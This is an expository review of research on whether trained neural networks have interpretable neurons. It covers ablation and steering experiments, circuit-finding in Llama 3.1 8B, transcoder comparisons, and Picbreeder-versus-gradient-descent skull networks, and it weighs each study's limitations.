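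Neurons do better than random directions, but other directions can do better still. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, looked for such directions in an early layer of ResNet50, another image classifier. They sorted images into 256 clusters according to the layer's activations and treated the centre of each cluster as a direction. For each direction, they used a separate image network to measure how similar its five most activating images were to each other. The 256 cluster directions scored higher than both the layer's 256 neurons and directions from a sparse autoencoder.

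The comparison may somewhat favor the clusters, because the method groups images that have similar activations and then scores a direction higher if its top images are similar. The similarity measure is also only a rough approximation of human judgment. Its agreement with human choices was highest on the early layers of ResNet50, where it reached 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

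Klindt and colleagues also added the activations of pairs of neurons. Most pairs scored lower than the better neuron did alone, but a good fraction scored higher. Neurons that were already easy to interpret had the least to gain. One would expect this if some neurons in a layer match a feature and others carry only part of one.

Klindt and colleagues also suggested why some neurons match features better than others. When ReLU leaves only one of two neurons active, that neuron has to represent the input alone. They therefore predicted that neurons which often fire while the others are quiet would be easier to interpret. Consistent with this, neurons whose activity rose and fell with the rest of the layer tended to have lower scores.

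### Whether better networks have clearer neurons

If sensible outputs came from sensible neurons, more accurate networks should have more neurons that people can describe. Early evidence suggested that they do. In *Network Dissection*, ResNet had detectors for the most concepts, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. For each of several networks, Bau and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to recognise human actions from the activations of the last convolutional layer. The classifiers tended to do better on networks with more object detectors.

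In other comparisons in the same work, accuracy and the number of detectors moved in opposite directions. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, raised AlexNet's accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but greatly reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suspected that it lets the network rotate its axes more easily during training. In another experiment, they simplified the end of AlexNet and tripled the width of its last convolutional layer from 256 neurons to 768. Accuracy fell by half a percentage point, but the layer had detectors for many more concepts. Widening it further, to 1,024 or 2,048 neurons, added few new concepts. The effect of width also complicates the ranking of architectures, since a layer with more neurons has more chances to match a concept on the list.

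Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, avoided this problem by scoring neurons individually. They compared nine image models, ranging in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had learned from about 1 million images and others from 400 million. They had two reasons to expect scale to help. Larger models have more neurons, so features might not have to share them. Models trained on more data also make decisions more like people's, perhaps because they rely on features that people also use.

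They picked 84 units at random from each model and recruited more than 1,900 people online. For each unit, a participant saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it very little. The participant then had to choose which of two new images activated the unit more. Guessing would be right half the time.

When the examples were photographs, participants predicted neurons correctly about 80% of the time for every model. They did no better on any of the newer models than on GoogLeNet, and slightly worse on the most recent designs. The models' accuracy at classifying images ranged from roughly 60% to 85%, but it was unrelated to how well people could predict their neurons. When participants saw generated images instead of photographs, the neurons of the more accurate models may have been harder to predict.

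If participants either knew the answer or guessed, an average of 80% means they knew it only 60% of the time. The researchers also made the task as easy as they could by taking the two new images from the extremes of the unit's range. Performance fell sharply when they used images with less extreme activations. A neuron can also get a high score without being monosemantic. Someone who sees cat faces and car fronts among the examples for 4e:55 could correctly choose a new picture of a car without finding any description that covers both.

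The two studies can both be right because they measure different things. A deeper network could have detectors for more concepts even though its typical neuron is no easier to predict. But the claim that every neuron in a good network is sensible concerns the typical neuron, and Zimmermann and colleagues, who compared networks with a wide range of accuracy, found it no easier to predict in the more accurate ones.

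*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extended the scoring method from *Network Dissection* to descriptions that combine concepts with "and", "or" and "not". The single-concept method had labelled one neuron a bullring detector, with a score of 0.05. A longer description, which included baseball fields and tennis courts but excluded football fields, raised the score to 0.17, so the neuron seems to detect sports fields in general.

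Descriptions of up to ten concepts raised the average score from 0.059 to 0.099 across the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of an image network. Most of the neurons' behaviour was still unexplained. The researchers inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 69% responded to a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% were polysemantic. For some of the meaningful ones, a person had to supply the idea that the description missed. The objects in "cradle or bus or fire escape", for example, all have vertical rails, which weren't on the list of concepts.

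Mu and Andreas then asked whether the network is more often right when its more describable neurons are active. For each neuron, they compared the score of its description with the network's accuracy on the inputs that made it fire. The correlation was 0.31 on a scale from −1 to 1. For a language network that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, the correlation was −0.60.

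The language network's describable neurons explain the reversal. They are easy to describe because they do something too simple for the task. One fires when the first sentence mentions a man and the second doesn't, and it pushes the network towards answering that the sentences contradict each other. Others fire on words such as "sleeping", which often appear in contradictory pairs in the training data. These shortcuts work often enough for the network to learn them, but they don't capture the meaning of the sentences.

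The most describable neurons here were active when the network did worse, which counts against the expectation that a good network needs describable neurons. This is less direct evidence about better and worse networks, because each correlation compares neurons within a single network. The available descriptions also covered only individual words, parts of speech and the amount of overlap between the sentences, so a neuron that responded to a subtler relation between the sentences would have scored badly even if its behaviour was sensible.

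### What training adds

In the AlexNet that Bau and colleagues followed through training, detectors for objects and their parts began to appear after about 10,000 steps. Networks that started from different random weights ended up with similar numbers of detectors. The detectors responded to different things depending on the task. A network trained to add colour to black-and-white pictures had almost no colour detectors, because it never received colour as an input. Networks trained on scenes had more detectors than networks trained on single objects, perhaps because recognising a kitchen involves recognising many of the objects in it.

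This suggests that training has a large effect on what neurons respond to, though it doesn't show that people can predict neurons only in trained networks. Klindt and colleagues tested this by repeating their comparison on an untrained ResNet50, whose weights were still random. Its cluster directions already scored higher than its neurons, and simple properties such as average colour predicted both quite well. After training, the category of the object in the picture became a better predictor.

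Even a neuron with random weights responds to some colours more than others. If it happens to have large positive weights for red and negative ones for green, it will fire on red pictures, and "red" may describe it well. A short description that fits a neuron is therefore weak evidence that the neuron learned anything. A neuron that fits the description "dog" is much harder to explain without training, because pictures of dogs vary widely in colour and texture.

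Language models raise the same problem, though much of the work on them has moved from neurons to features learned by sparse autoencoders. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues decomposed the activations of 512 neurons in a small, one-layer language model into more than 4,000 features. People found the features considerably easier to interpret than the neurons. This fits the theory of superposition, but the autoencoder had an advantage. Its training favoured directions that are rarely active, and it could use about eight directions for every neuron.

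Researchers usually can't read through thousands of features, so they have another language model describe each one and test how well the description predicts where the feature is active. Bricken and colleagues found that the descriptions scored clearly higher on this test for their trained model than for one with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made the same comparison on larger models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on models from the Pythia family, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights.

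The researchers gave the scoring model passages with certain words highlighted, and it used only the description to predict whether the feature was active on those words. Scores for the random models were often close to those for the trained ones, particularly in the larger models. To check that the test could fail, the researchers also replaced each word's usual numerical code in a trained model with random noise, so that the same word had a different code every time it appeared. Scores then fell to about chance.

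A model with random weights can score well because text already has a simple structure. Any passage contains only a few of the many words in the language. Suppose z lists which words are present, and the model receives a compressed version, x = Dz. Multiplying x by a random matrix W gives WDz, which is another compressed version of the same list. An autoencoder may be able to recover individual words from it, and a feature that fires on a single word is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues showed with toy models that random networks can preserve this structure and perhaps strengthen it, but they left open which effect matters more in Pythia.

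In the random versions of the largest model Heap and colleagues tested, one feature fired on the word "small", another on "tasks" and a third on the "Stark" in both "Tony Stark" and "Starkville". In the trained model, features in later layers tended to fire on a wider range of words. Heap and colleagues measured this range for each feature and compared it with the feature's score. In the random models, features that fired on many different words usually had poor descriptions. Only the trained model also had such features that matched their descriptions well.

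Heap and colleagues tested autoencoder features, so their result doesn't show how many of Pythia's neurons can be described. But it limits how much a high score can prove, for neurons as well as learned features. A neuron that fires on one word would score very well, and a random network could contain one by chance.

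## Removing and altering single neurons

The dog detector whose outgoing weights were close to zero would pass every test in the previous section, even though the network barely uses it. To find out what a neuron contributes, researchers have to change its activation, leave the rest of the network alone, and see how the output changes.

### Ablation, steering and attribution

An ablation usually sets a neuron's activation to either zero or its average. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, compared the two on networks that sort small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. Using the average did more damage, although it sounds like the more neutral choice. This may be because ReLU neurons often output zero, while their exact average may be a rare value. In a network whose neurons are seldom near zero, setting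 them to zero could do more damage.

Steering multiplies a neuron's activation by a chosen number α. An α of 1 changes nothing, 0 ablates the neuron, 2 doubles its activation and −1 reverses the sign. Steering allows more detailed predictions than ablation does. If a neuron makes a language model name a capital city, the model should become more likely to name one as α rises and less likely as α falls.

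Ablation and steering both need a separate run of the network for each neuron, which is slow when there are hundreds of thousands. Gradient-based attribution estimates the effects of all of them together. If m is a number that summarises the output, v is a neuron's activation and v₀ is the value it would be set to, the estimated effect is

(v − v₀) × ∂m/∂v.

The procedure that computes slopes for gradient descent can compute these slopes for every neuron in a single pass.

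The estimate is exact only if m is a linear function of v. Suppose m = ReLU(v − 1) and v is 3. Setting v to zero lowers m from 2 to 0, a drop of 2, but the slope at 3 is 1, so the estimated drop is 3 × 1 = 3. Integrated gradients instead averages the slope along the whole path from 0 to 3. The slope is zero for the first third of the path and one for the rest, so the average is 2/3 and the estimate is 2, which is correct. In practice the method samples the slope at a limited number of points, and ten evenly spaced points give 2.1. Attribution scores are therefore estimates of an ablation's effect, and researchers still have to check them by running the ablation.

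### Removing more and more neurons

Morcos and colleagues tested whether networks that generalise depend less on single neurons than networks that memorise. They trained a small network on handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer network on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. They trained some copies on the true labels and others on partly or completely shuffled labels. They then ablated increasing numbers of neurons in a random order, setting them to zero, and plotted the remaining accuracy. They measured accuracy on the training examples because a network trained on shuffled labels has nothing to generalise.

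Every accuracy curve started near 100% and ended at chance. The curves for networks trained on shuffled labels fell sooner, though a higher share of wrong labels didn't always mean an earlier fall. Adding random noise to all the neurons at once also harmed these networks more, so the difference isn't limited to the neuron basis. Morcos and colleagues had expected this because memorising takes more of a network's capacity. A rule about wheels can cover thousands of photographs of cars, but random labels have to be stored case by case, so a randomly chosen neuron in a network that memorises is more likely to hold necessary information.

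To rule out label shuffling as the cause, the researchers trained 200 networks of the same design on the true CIFAR-10 labels. The five that generalised best withstood the removal of neurons better than the five that generalised worst. These networks differed in their learning rate (the size of the training steps) as well as their random starting weights, so the learning rate may have affected both generalisation and robustness. Still, among CIFAR-10 networks trained with different settings, the area under the removal curve had a 0.914 correlation with accuracy on new images. When the researchers used this area to choose among 48 settings, the one with the largest area was among the five best 83% of the time.

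A typical neuron mattered least in the well-trained networks and most in the networks that had memorised random labels, which counts against the expectation that good training makes every neuron important. This is consistent with the earlier argument from weight decay, under which each surviving neuron must lower the penalised loss, but possibly only by a tiny amount. It does mean that finding neurons a network can't do without is no evidence that the network is well trained.

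Removing a neuron may have little effect because other neurons carry copies of the same information, so a small effect doesn't show that the neuron is idle. Morcos and colleagues saw signs of such copying in networks trained with dropout. These networks lost little training accuracy until the share of neurons removed exceeded the share that dropout had silenced during training. Beyond that point, the networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy much faster than the others.

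The researchers also tested whether the neurons that look most meaningful are the ones that matter. They measured each neuron's class selectivity,

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is its average activation on the class that excites it most and μ_rest is its average on all the other classes. A neuron that averages 3 on aeroplanes and 1 on everything else scores 0.5, and one that fires only on aeroplanes scores 1. If selective neurons did most of the work, removing them should have raised the loss most. On handwritten digits the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095, and on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so the more selective neurons tended to matter less. The early layers accounted for most of that negative correlation, and the later layers showed no relationship. On ImageNet, too, removing selective neurons did no more damage than removing others.

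Batch normalisation made the networks more robust to the removal of neurons, and it made individual neurons less selective. This fits with *Network Dissection*, which found fewer concept detectors in networks with batch normalisation.

Class selectivity is a narrow measure, though. A curve detector responds to wheels, cups and snakes, so it would score low even though we can describe it very well. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that they hadn't measured selectivity for features. Their result is evidence against the idea that a network depends mainly on neurons that each pick out one class, but it is much weaker evidence about describable neurons in general.

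### Claims that an experiment could refute

In their 2020 position paper *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Morcos and Leavitt objected that researchers too readily draw conclusions from pictures of what excites a neuron. Such pictures encourage people to assume that the neuron usually behaves as pictured, that it is responsible for a distinct part of the task, and that the network as a whole works like the neuron.

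One paper uses neurons that respond to particular features to show how a vague claim can become a testable one. The claim that these neurons are "the foundation" of how networks function can't be refuted, because it doesn't specify what would count against it. The claim that such neurons should exist if they matter is testable, but finding some proves little without knowing how many would occur by chance. A better claim is that removing them lowers accuracy. The strongest version in the paper predicts that removing a neuron selective for curves will hurt performance on images with round objects, and hurt it more the more selective the neuron is. A competing hypothesis is that the network represents curves across many neurons, in which case removing that combined direction should do more damage than removing any single neuron.

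The removal experiments that Morcos and Leavitt reviewed gave mixed results. Donnelly and Roegiest removed a well-known "sentiment neuron" from a language model, and the model still detected sentiment about as well as before. But Dalvi and colleagues found that removing neurons selective for linguistic features did more harm than removing less selective ones. Amjad and colleagues confirmed that selectivity was a poor guide to the effect of removing one neuron, but selectivity seemed mildly beneficial when they removed many neurons together, a difference that redundancy could explain.

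Even with better measurement, ablation can't show whether a network ever needed to learn a neuron, because the rest of the network learned its weights with that neuron in place. Leavitt and Morcos therefore trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity. The networks largely didn't need selective neurons, and some performed better without them.

Removing four neurons from the scene classifier that Bau, Zhu and colleagues studied in 2020 badly damaged its recognition of ski resorts. That result doesn't necessarily conflict with the findings of Morcos and colleagues, who measured the loss over all classes rather than a single one. Each ImageNet class makes up about 0.1% of the images, so removing a neuron that only one class relied on would hardly affect the overall loss. The scene classifier's overall accuracy also barely changed when it lost the 20 neurons that mattered most for ski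 resorts. The difference in measures explains less of the CIFAR-10 result, because failing to recognise one of ten classes could lower overall accuracy by up to ten percentage points.

Morcos and Leavitt praised *GAN Dissection*, earlier work by Bau and colleagues on neurons in networks that generate images, because it identified sets of neurons and showed that altering them controls whether things such as windows and people appear in the picture. The claim was about a specific change in the output, and the experiment could have refuted it.

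### Small circuits of neurons in a language model

Most of these experiments used image classifiers. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons behind particular behaviours in Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B. The model alternates between attention blocks, which move information from one token to another, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, which contain the neurons. An MLP block multiplies its neurons' activations by a matrix of output weights and adds the result to a running total that later blocks take as input.

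Earlier comparisons between neurons and sparse autoencoders used the outputs of this multiplication. These outputs have no privileged basis, because the block doesn't apply a nonlinear function to each one. When Arora and colleagues used the activations before the multiplication instead, they found circuits about 100 times smaller.

They tested this on subject-verb agreement. After "The parents" the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The parent" it should prefer "is". Harder examples put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each of four sentence types, the method worked as follows:

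1. Run the model on both sentences of a pair and record how much each neuron's activation differs between them.
2. Let m be the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the wrong one, and compute the slope of m with respect to each activation.
3. Multiply the difference by the slope and average the result over 300 pairs.
4. Keep the neurons with the highest averages, fix all the others at their mean activation, and measure m on 40 new pairs.

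Arora and colleagues first used integrated gradients for the slopes in step 2, and then a method called RelP. RelP takes its slopes from a simplified copy of the model, where linear operations replace the nonlinear ones but give the same result on the sentence being studied. For example, Llama uses the function x·σ(x), where σ(x) rises from 0 to 1 as x grows. At x = 2, σ(x) is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. The ordinary slope there is 1.09, and multiplying it by 2 gives 2.18, more than the output itself. RelP holds σ(x) fixed at 0.88, so the slope is 0.88 and the product is exactly 1.76. Where the model multiplies two numbers, RelP halves the slopes. Otherwise, in 3 × 4 = 12, each factor would get credit for the full 12. The simplified copy is used only for the slopes, and step 4 uses the original model.

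Arora and colleagues scored each circuit by its faithfulness,

(m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none),

where m_full comes from the intact model and m_none from the model with every candidate neuron fixed at its mean. A perfect circuit scores 1. They also did the reverse, fixing the circuit's neurons and leaving the rest free, which should give a score near 0 if the circuit has left nothing important out.

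With integrated gradients, circuits made of neurons had to be somewhat larger than circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. With RelP, that gap closed, and about 200 of Llama 3.1 8B's more than 450,000 neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both tests (the abstract gives the number as roughly 10²). The autoencoder circuits could also include the autoencoder's reconstruction error as an extra component, which compensated for its imperfect reconstruction.

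This shows that a few neurons are enough to control the choice of verb. They don't produce the sentence on their own, because the attention blocks still run. Fixing the other neurons at their means also preserves anything they contribute equally to every sentence, such as the information that a verb comes next.

The result doesn't show that any of the 200 neurons can be described, because they were selected without regard to what they respond to. A neuron could fire on plural nouns, Python code and French surnames and still get a high score, because the test sentences contain plural nouns but no code or surnames. The connections between the neurons are also far from readable. Recovering just over 80% of the behaviour from connections as well as neurons took about 100,000 connections. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret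 easily.

Arora and colleagues' second experiment comes closer to testing descriptions. They asked a chat version of the model 50 questions, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer "Austin", the model presumably must first get from Dallas to Texas. They used attribution to pick out 257 neurons for the Dallas question. They already had automatically written descriptions of the model's neurons, and they chose 23 neurons whose descriptions seemed particularly meaningful. These fell into six groups, with labels such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

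Arora and colleagues found that steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in ways that matched the groups' labels. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named another state's capital. Steering the sixth group, labelled "state", had no such effect. They also steered a single neuron across all 50 questions. Its description was the word "is" in connection with state capitals, and altering its activation could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the questions.

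That neuron is "sensible" in all three senses. It has a description, the model uses it, and changing it has roughly the effect one would predict. But the researchers selected the 23 neurons partly because their descriptions made sense, and they chose the steering strength separately for each group. The experiment doesn't show how many of the other 234 neurons can be described.

### Transcoder features that match neurons

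Researchers often trace circuits with transcoders because they expect neurons to be too hard to interpret. A transcoder is a second network trained to predict an MLP block's output from its input, using a few active features out of a large set. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, only reconstructs the activations at one place. Each transcoder feature has one direction that determines which inputs activate it and another that it adds to the output, just as a neuron has incoming and outgoing weights.

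Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, checked how many of these features are close copies of neurons. They called a feature a "neuron feature" if both of its directions had a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron (identical directions score 1 and directions at right angles score 0). Neurons in these models can have negative or positive activations, so the researchers treated each sign as a separate unit.

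Across 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, neuron features were a minority of the features but accounted for about half of all feature activations in late layers. They were much rarer in early layers. They were also more reproducible than other features. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In the smallest pair, about 9,800 of the 32,000 features had a close match in the other transcoder, and 78% of those were neuron features. With a million features, only about 22,000 had a match, and 48% of those were neuron features.

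An intervention suggests that the model uses some of the matching neurons. Feucht and colleagues had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found the corresponding neuron features in a transcoder. When they removed those features' contributions, the model's accuracy on addition fell from 94.3% to 30.6%.

These results strengthen the case for neurons as units of calculation, but they don't mean that every neuron can be described. In an automated test that used only the strongest activations, neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features. They did noticeably worse when the examples came from their whole range of activation. Neuron features typically fire about a third as often as the neurons they match, so a transcoder may get a cleaner feature partly by ignoring the neuron's weaker activations.

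Transcoders can also find things that no single neuron represents cleanly. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases. For about three quarters of them, the chosen transcoder feature fired on the phrase, while the chosen neurons almost never did. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it used three polysemantic neurons, and the transcoder combined neurons into a feature for red. It isn't clear how many such features the model itself uses. In one of the two training set-ups, many features that didn't match neurons stayed close to their random starting directions, so the training method may partly explain why they reproduced poorly.

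### Whether a combination of neurons is unique

In *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) judged neurons much less favourably. They looked for the basic units of a model's representations and scored candidates on faithfulness and stability. Faithfulness (R²) measures how well the units reconstruct the original activations, and neurons score a perfect 1 because they are the parts the model itself uses. But neurons scored only 0.5% on stability, compared with 68.2% for features from existing sparse autoencoders.

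The stability score measures whether a sum of a few units could equally well be the sum of a few different ones. It doesn't measure whether training the model again would produce the same neurons, as the name suggests. Take three units in a plane, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The total (1, 1) could come from the first two units, each with strength 1, or from the third alone with strength 1.41, so no one could tell from the total alone which units had been active.

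A theorem gives a condition that rules this out. If μ is the largest overlap between any two directions and K is the largest number of units active at once, the combination is unique whenever

μ < 1/(2K − 1).

The overlap must stay below 0.2 with three active units and below about 0.01 with fifty. Real units rarely meet this condition in the worst case, so Hu and colleagues relaxed it. They replaced μ with the overlap that a share q of all pairs don't exceed, and K with the number of active units that a share q of inputs don't exceed. The stability score is the largest q for which the condition still holds.

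Neurons score poorly partly because so many can be active at once. The exact score therefore depends on what counts as active, which matters in models like Llama, whose neurons are rarely exactly zero. Arora and colleagues, and Shabalin and Piotrowski, avoided much of this problem by keeping only the neurons with the largest effects or activations.

The theorem doesn't establish Hu and colleagues' conclusion that the low score implies neurons are polysemantic. It guarantees a unique combination when its condition holds, but the combination may still be unique when the condition fails. Researchers can also read each neuron's activation directly rather than inferring it from the total. The ambiguity matters more for the later blocks of the model, which receive only the total.

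Hu and colleagues then trained their own sparse autoencoders, whose units scored above 99% for both faithfulness and stability. A language model rated these units as more monosemantic than neurons. However, the researchers trained the autoencoders mainly on activations from names of people, places and products, and tested them on such names, which cover a much narrower range than ordinary text. None of the scores involved altering a unit to see how the model's output changed.

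The low stability score is compatible with Arora and colleagues' finding that steering one neuron can change an answer, because a neuron can have a predictable effect on a task even if its contribution is hard to separate from the total. Neither result shows whether a second model, trained from different starting weights, would have a neuron with the same function.

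## Networks with the same output and different neurons

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares all the neurons of two networks that arrived at the same outputs by different routes. This tests whether sensible outputs require sensible neurons, because if they did, the two networks would have to be about equally sensible inside. Rotating a layer gives a theoretical counterexample, but the comparison is more informative because people don't train networks by rotating their layers.

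Kumar and colleagues use the term "representational optimism" for the hope that good internal representations develop on their own as networks get more data and computation. They think that many researchers hold this view but few state it. They use pairs of networks that produce the same picture to question the assumption that better performance means better representations. People might naturally assume this about the language model GPT-3, for example, because it performed much better than GPT-2.

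### A network whose neurons can be drawn

Each network in the comparison draws a single picture by running once for every pixel. Its inputs are the pixel's x and y coordinates, which lie between −1 and 1, and the pixel's distance d from the centre. Its three outputs set the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness.

A picture of 256 by 256 pixels shows the network's output for all 65,536 of its inputs. Colouring each pixel by a hidden neuron's activation gives an equally complete picture of that neuron's behaviour. Researchers who study photograph classifiers, by contrast, have to guess from a sample of inputs what a neuron does on the rest.

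The neurons use several different nonlinear functions, including sine waves and a bell-shaped curve,

G(z) = 2e^(−z²) − 1.

This curve has the same value for z and −z. A neuron that computes G(x) has an activation of 0.56 at both x = 0.5 and x = −0.5, so its picture is symmetric about the vertical midline. Any later neuron whose inputs are all symmetric is also symmetric. A network can therefore establish symmetry once, in an early neuron, and reuse it in the neurons it builds from that one.

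### Breeding a skull and training a copy

The first network of each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures, each drawn by its own network, and picked one or more as parents. The site made the next generation by randomly changing the parents' weights, sometimes adding neurons or connections, and combining parents if the visitor had picked several. Visitors could publish a picture they liked, and others could continue breeding from it. The networks started small and grew over the generations.

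Picbreeder had no target picture, so a user whose picture of an egg began to look like a teapot could start breeding teapots. One line of descent led to a skull. Left-right symmetry appeared early in its ancestry, between the 20th and 36th iterations, and a face with eyes and a mouth appeared before anything resembling a skull.

Kumar and colleagues wanted gradient descent to learn the same skull in a comparable network. They tried three times to train the evolved network's original wiring, in which connections skip layers irregularly, but gradient descent got stuck each time. They therefore rearranged the network into ordinary layers, adding neurons that pass a value on unchanged wherever a connection had skipped a layer. The rearranged network performs exactly the same calculation. They then gave this layered design new random weights and trained it for 100,000 steps to reproduce the skull's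 colours, using every pixel at every step.

The trained skull looks the same as the evolved one. The two networks also have the same layers and nonlinear functions, so the evolved weights are one possible setting of the trained network's weights. A lack of capacity in the trained network therefore can't explain any difference in the kind of solution that training found.

### Two skulls from the inside

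In the evolved network, symmetry appears in the early layers and persists through the later ones. Only 24 neurons have distinct patterns, and the others repeat patterns from earlier layers. Separate neurons correspond to the overall shape of the skull and to features such as the eyes, nose and mouth.

Many of the trained network's neurons show fine, irregular patterns that look little like a skull, and there are far more distinct patterns than in the other network. Kumar and colleagues found that the two halves of the picture didn't become symmetric in any of the 12 layers before the output.

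They also swept single weights, gradually changing one weight and redrawing the picture at each value. One weight in the evolved network makes the mouth taller or shorter, and another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, the sweeps smear and distort the skull, nearly always breaking its symmetry. Two more pairs of networks gave similar results. In an evolved network that draws an apple, one weight swings the stem from side to side without changing the rest of the apple. In the trained version, a weight that changes the size of the apple also changes the stem.

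Kumar and colleagues describe such differences with two pairs of opposites. A representation is fractured if the network splits one idea into disconnected pieces that do the same job in different places, and unified if it represents the idea once and reuses it. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other, as the apple's size and stem do in the trained network, and factored if they can vary separately. The fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that networks trained towards a fixed objective, usually by gradient descent, tend to form representations that are both fractured and entangled.

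A tiny example shows what fracture is. Suppose a network has to output the distance from the vertical midline, |x|. It could use one neuron whose nonlinear function is the absolute value, or it could use two ReLU neurons, because

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The two networks have identical outputs. If one incoming weight in each increases by 20%, the network with a single neuron outputs 1.2|x|, which is still symmetric. The network with two neurons outputs 1.2x for positive x but still outputs |x| for negative x, because it computes the two sides independently.

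Both ReLU neurons are still easy to describe, since one is active on the right half of the picture and the other on the left. So a fractured representation can consist entirely of describable neurons, and counting them would not reveal the fracture. The trained skull network is worse because many of its neurons also lack an obvious description, which is a separate problem.

### Whether the skull refutes the expectation

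The expectation does not always hold. The trained network's output is as good as the evolved network's on every possible pixel, yet its neurons are much less orderly. This single counterexample can't establish what usually happens, and there are several reasons to be careful about drawing broader conclusions from it.

The trained network may be orderly in a different basis. Kumar and colleagues tested this with principal component analysis, which replaces a layer's neurons with new directions, ordered by how much of the variation in the layer's activations they account for. The resulting pictures were slightly more organised than those of the neurons but much less organised than those of the evolved network. This rules out only one alternative basis, since the directions with the most variation need not be the most meaningful.

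They therefore also ran sweeps that don't depend on the choice of basis. They picked a layer at random and changed a whole column of its weights along a random direction, which is equivalent to rotating the layer randomly and then sweeping one weight. The evolved network again produced meaningful variations and the trained network produced distortions.

Rotation only mixes the neurons of a layer, so if every neuron is symmetric, every mixture of them is too. No rotation can therefore turn a layer with asymmetric neurons into one where every direction is symmetric. Some directions in such a layer might still be symmetric. The network computes its output from weighted sums of the last hidden layer's activations, so at least one direction in that layer must come close to the finished skull. In the small example, neither ReLU neuron is symmetric, but their sum is. The claim that symmetry appears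 only at the output therefore applies to individual neurons and is a little too strong for the layer as a whole.

The unusual mix of nonlinear functions does not explain the disorder either. When Kumar and colleagues trained networks that used only ReLU, the neurons still showed recognisable skull shapes overlaid with erratic fine patterns, which cancelled out in the network's output.

A network has a great many weights, so the evidence from single-weight sweeps depends on which sweeps one looks at. Kumar and colleagues tried to pick sweeps that showed each network at its best but were still typical of the majority, and they published all the others. This was fair, but they judged by eye whether a sweep was "meaningful" and gave no score for how often sweeps preserved symmetry. They could easily have computed one by comparing each pixel with its mirror image.

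The sweeps also test how well a picture holds up when the weights change, which Picbreeder had selected for. Every new generation consisted of networks with altered weights, and people kept the ones they liked, so lineages whose pictures degraded after small changes were presumably less likely to survive. Gradient descent did not optimize for how the picture would look with different weights. This difference helps explain the result without undermining it, but it means that orderly sweeps are not simply a sign that a network has learned the picture well.

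It also isn't clear that gradient descent is the cause. Woolley and Stanley had earlier used Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm to reproduce Picbreeder pictures as fixed targets, without people making the selections. The resulting networks had considerably more neurons and connections than the originals. This suggests that aiming directly at a target may matter more than the choice of algorithm. Kumar and colleagues explicitly avoid claiming that gradient descent always has this effect.

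Some of the disorder may be left over from the random starting weights. Kumar and colleagues describe a training loss that includes only the squared error of the picture, without weight decay, so any weight that doesn't affect the picture keeps its starting value. The evolved network began with very few connections, whereas the layered copy began with random weights throughout.

The most serious limitation is that the trained network never had to generalise, because its training data included every pixel. A network that had merely memorised 65,536 colours would look just as good, so the result doesn't establish that the trained network is well-trained in the sense used here. The trained network could have been tested on points between the training pixels, since these networks can draw at any resolution and the evolved skull defines colours for those points. Without that test, the experiment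 shows only that perfect outputs on the training data can come from disorderly neurons, which networks trained on random labels had already made likely.

### From one picture to a language model

Kumar and colleagues use the skull as an analogy for a language model. The whole picture stands for everything the model can do, and each pixel stands for one possible prompt. By this analogy, a model could answer every question correctly and still be an "imposter" that lacks the organisation you would expect from its answers.

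The analogy separates behaviour from organisation well, but it leaves out much of what might push a language model towards unified representations. The skull network is trained on one symmetric object, and nothing in its loss rewards it for using the symmetry. In a language model's training data, the same regularity appears in countless different contexts, and the model can't store each case separately. Kumar and colleagues ask what would happen if a network had to draw two skulls, or eight, or trillions, and suggest that it might at some point start to use a single representation of symmetry, but they left that experiment for future work.

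Their evidence from language models mostly concerns behaviour. GPT-3 correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as ten animals each time. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh items in a list of numbers but not in a list of words. Its image generator could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's.

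Such failures could come from separate mechanisms for the same task, or from a single mechanism that the model sometimes fails to apply, and three trials per prompt can't distinguish the two. GPT-4 no longer made the counting mistake, but Kumar and colleagues reply that the fracture may persist underneath, as it does in the skull. That may be true, but then correct answers can't count against the hypothesis even though wrong answers count for it, so only an internal measurement could settle the question.

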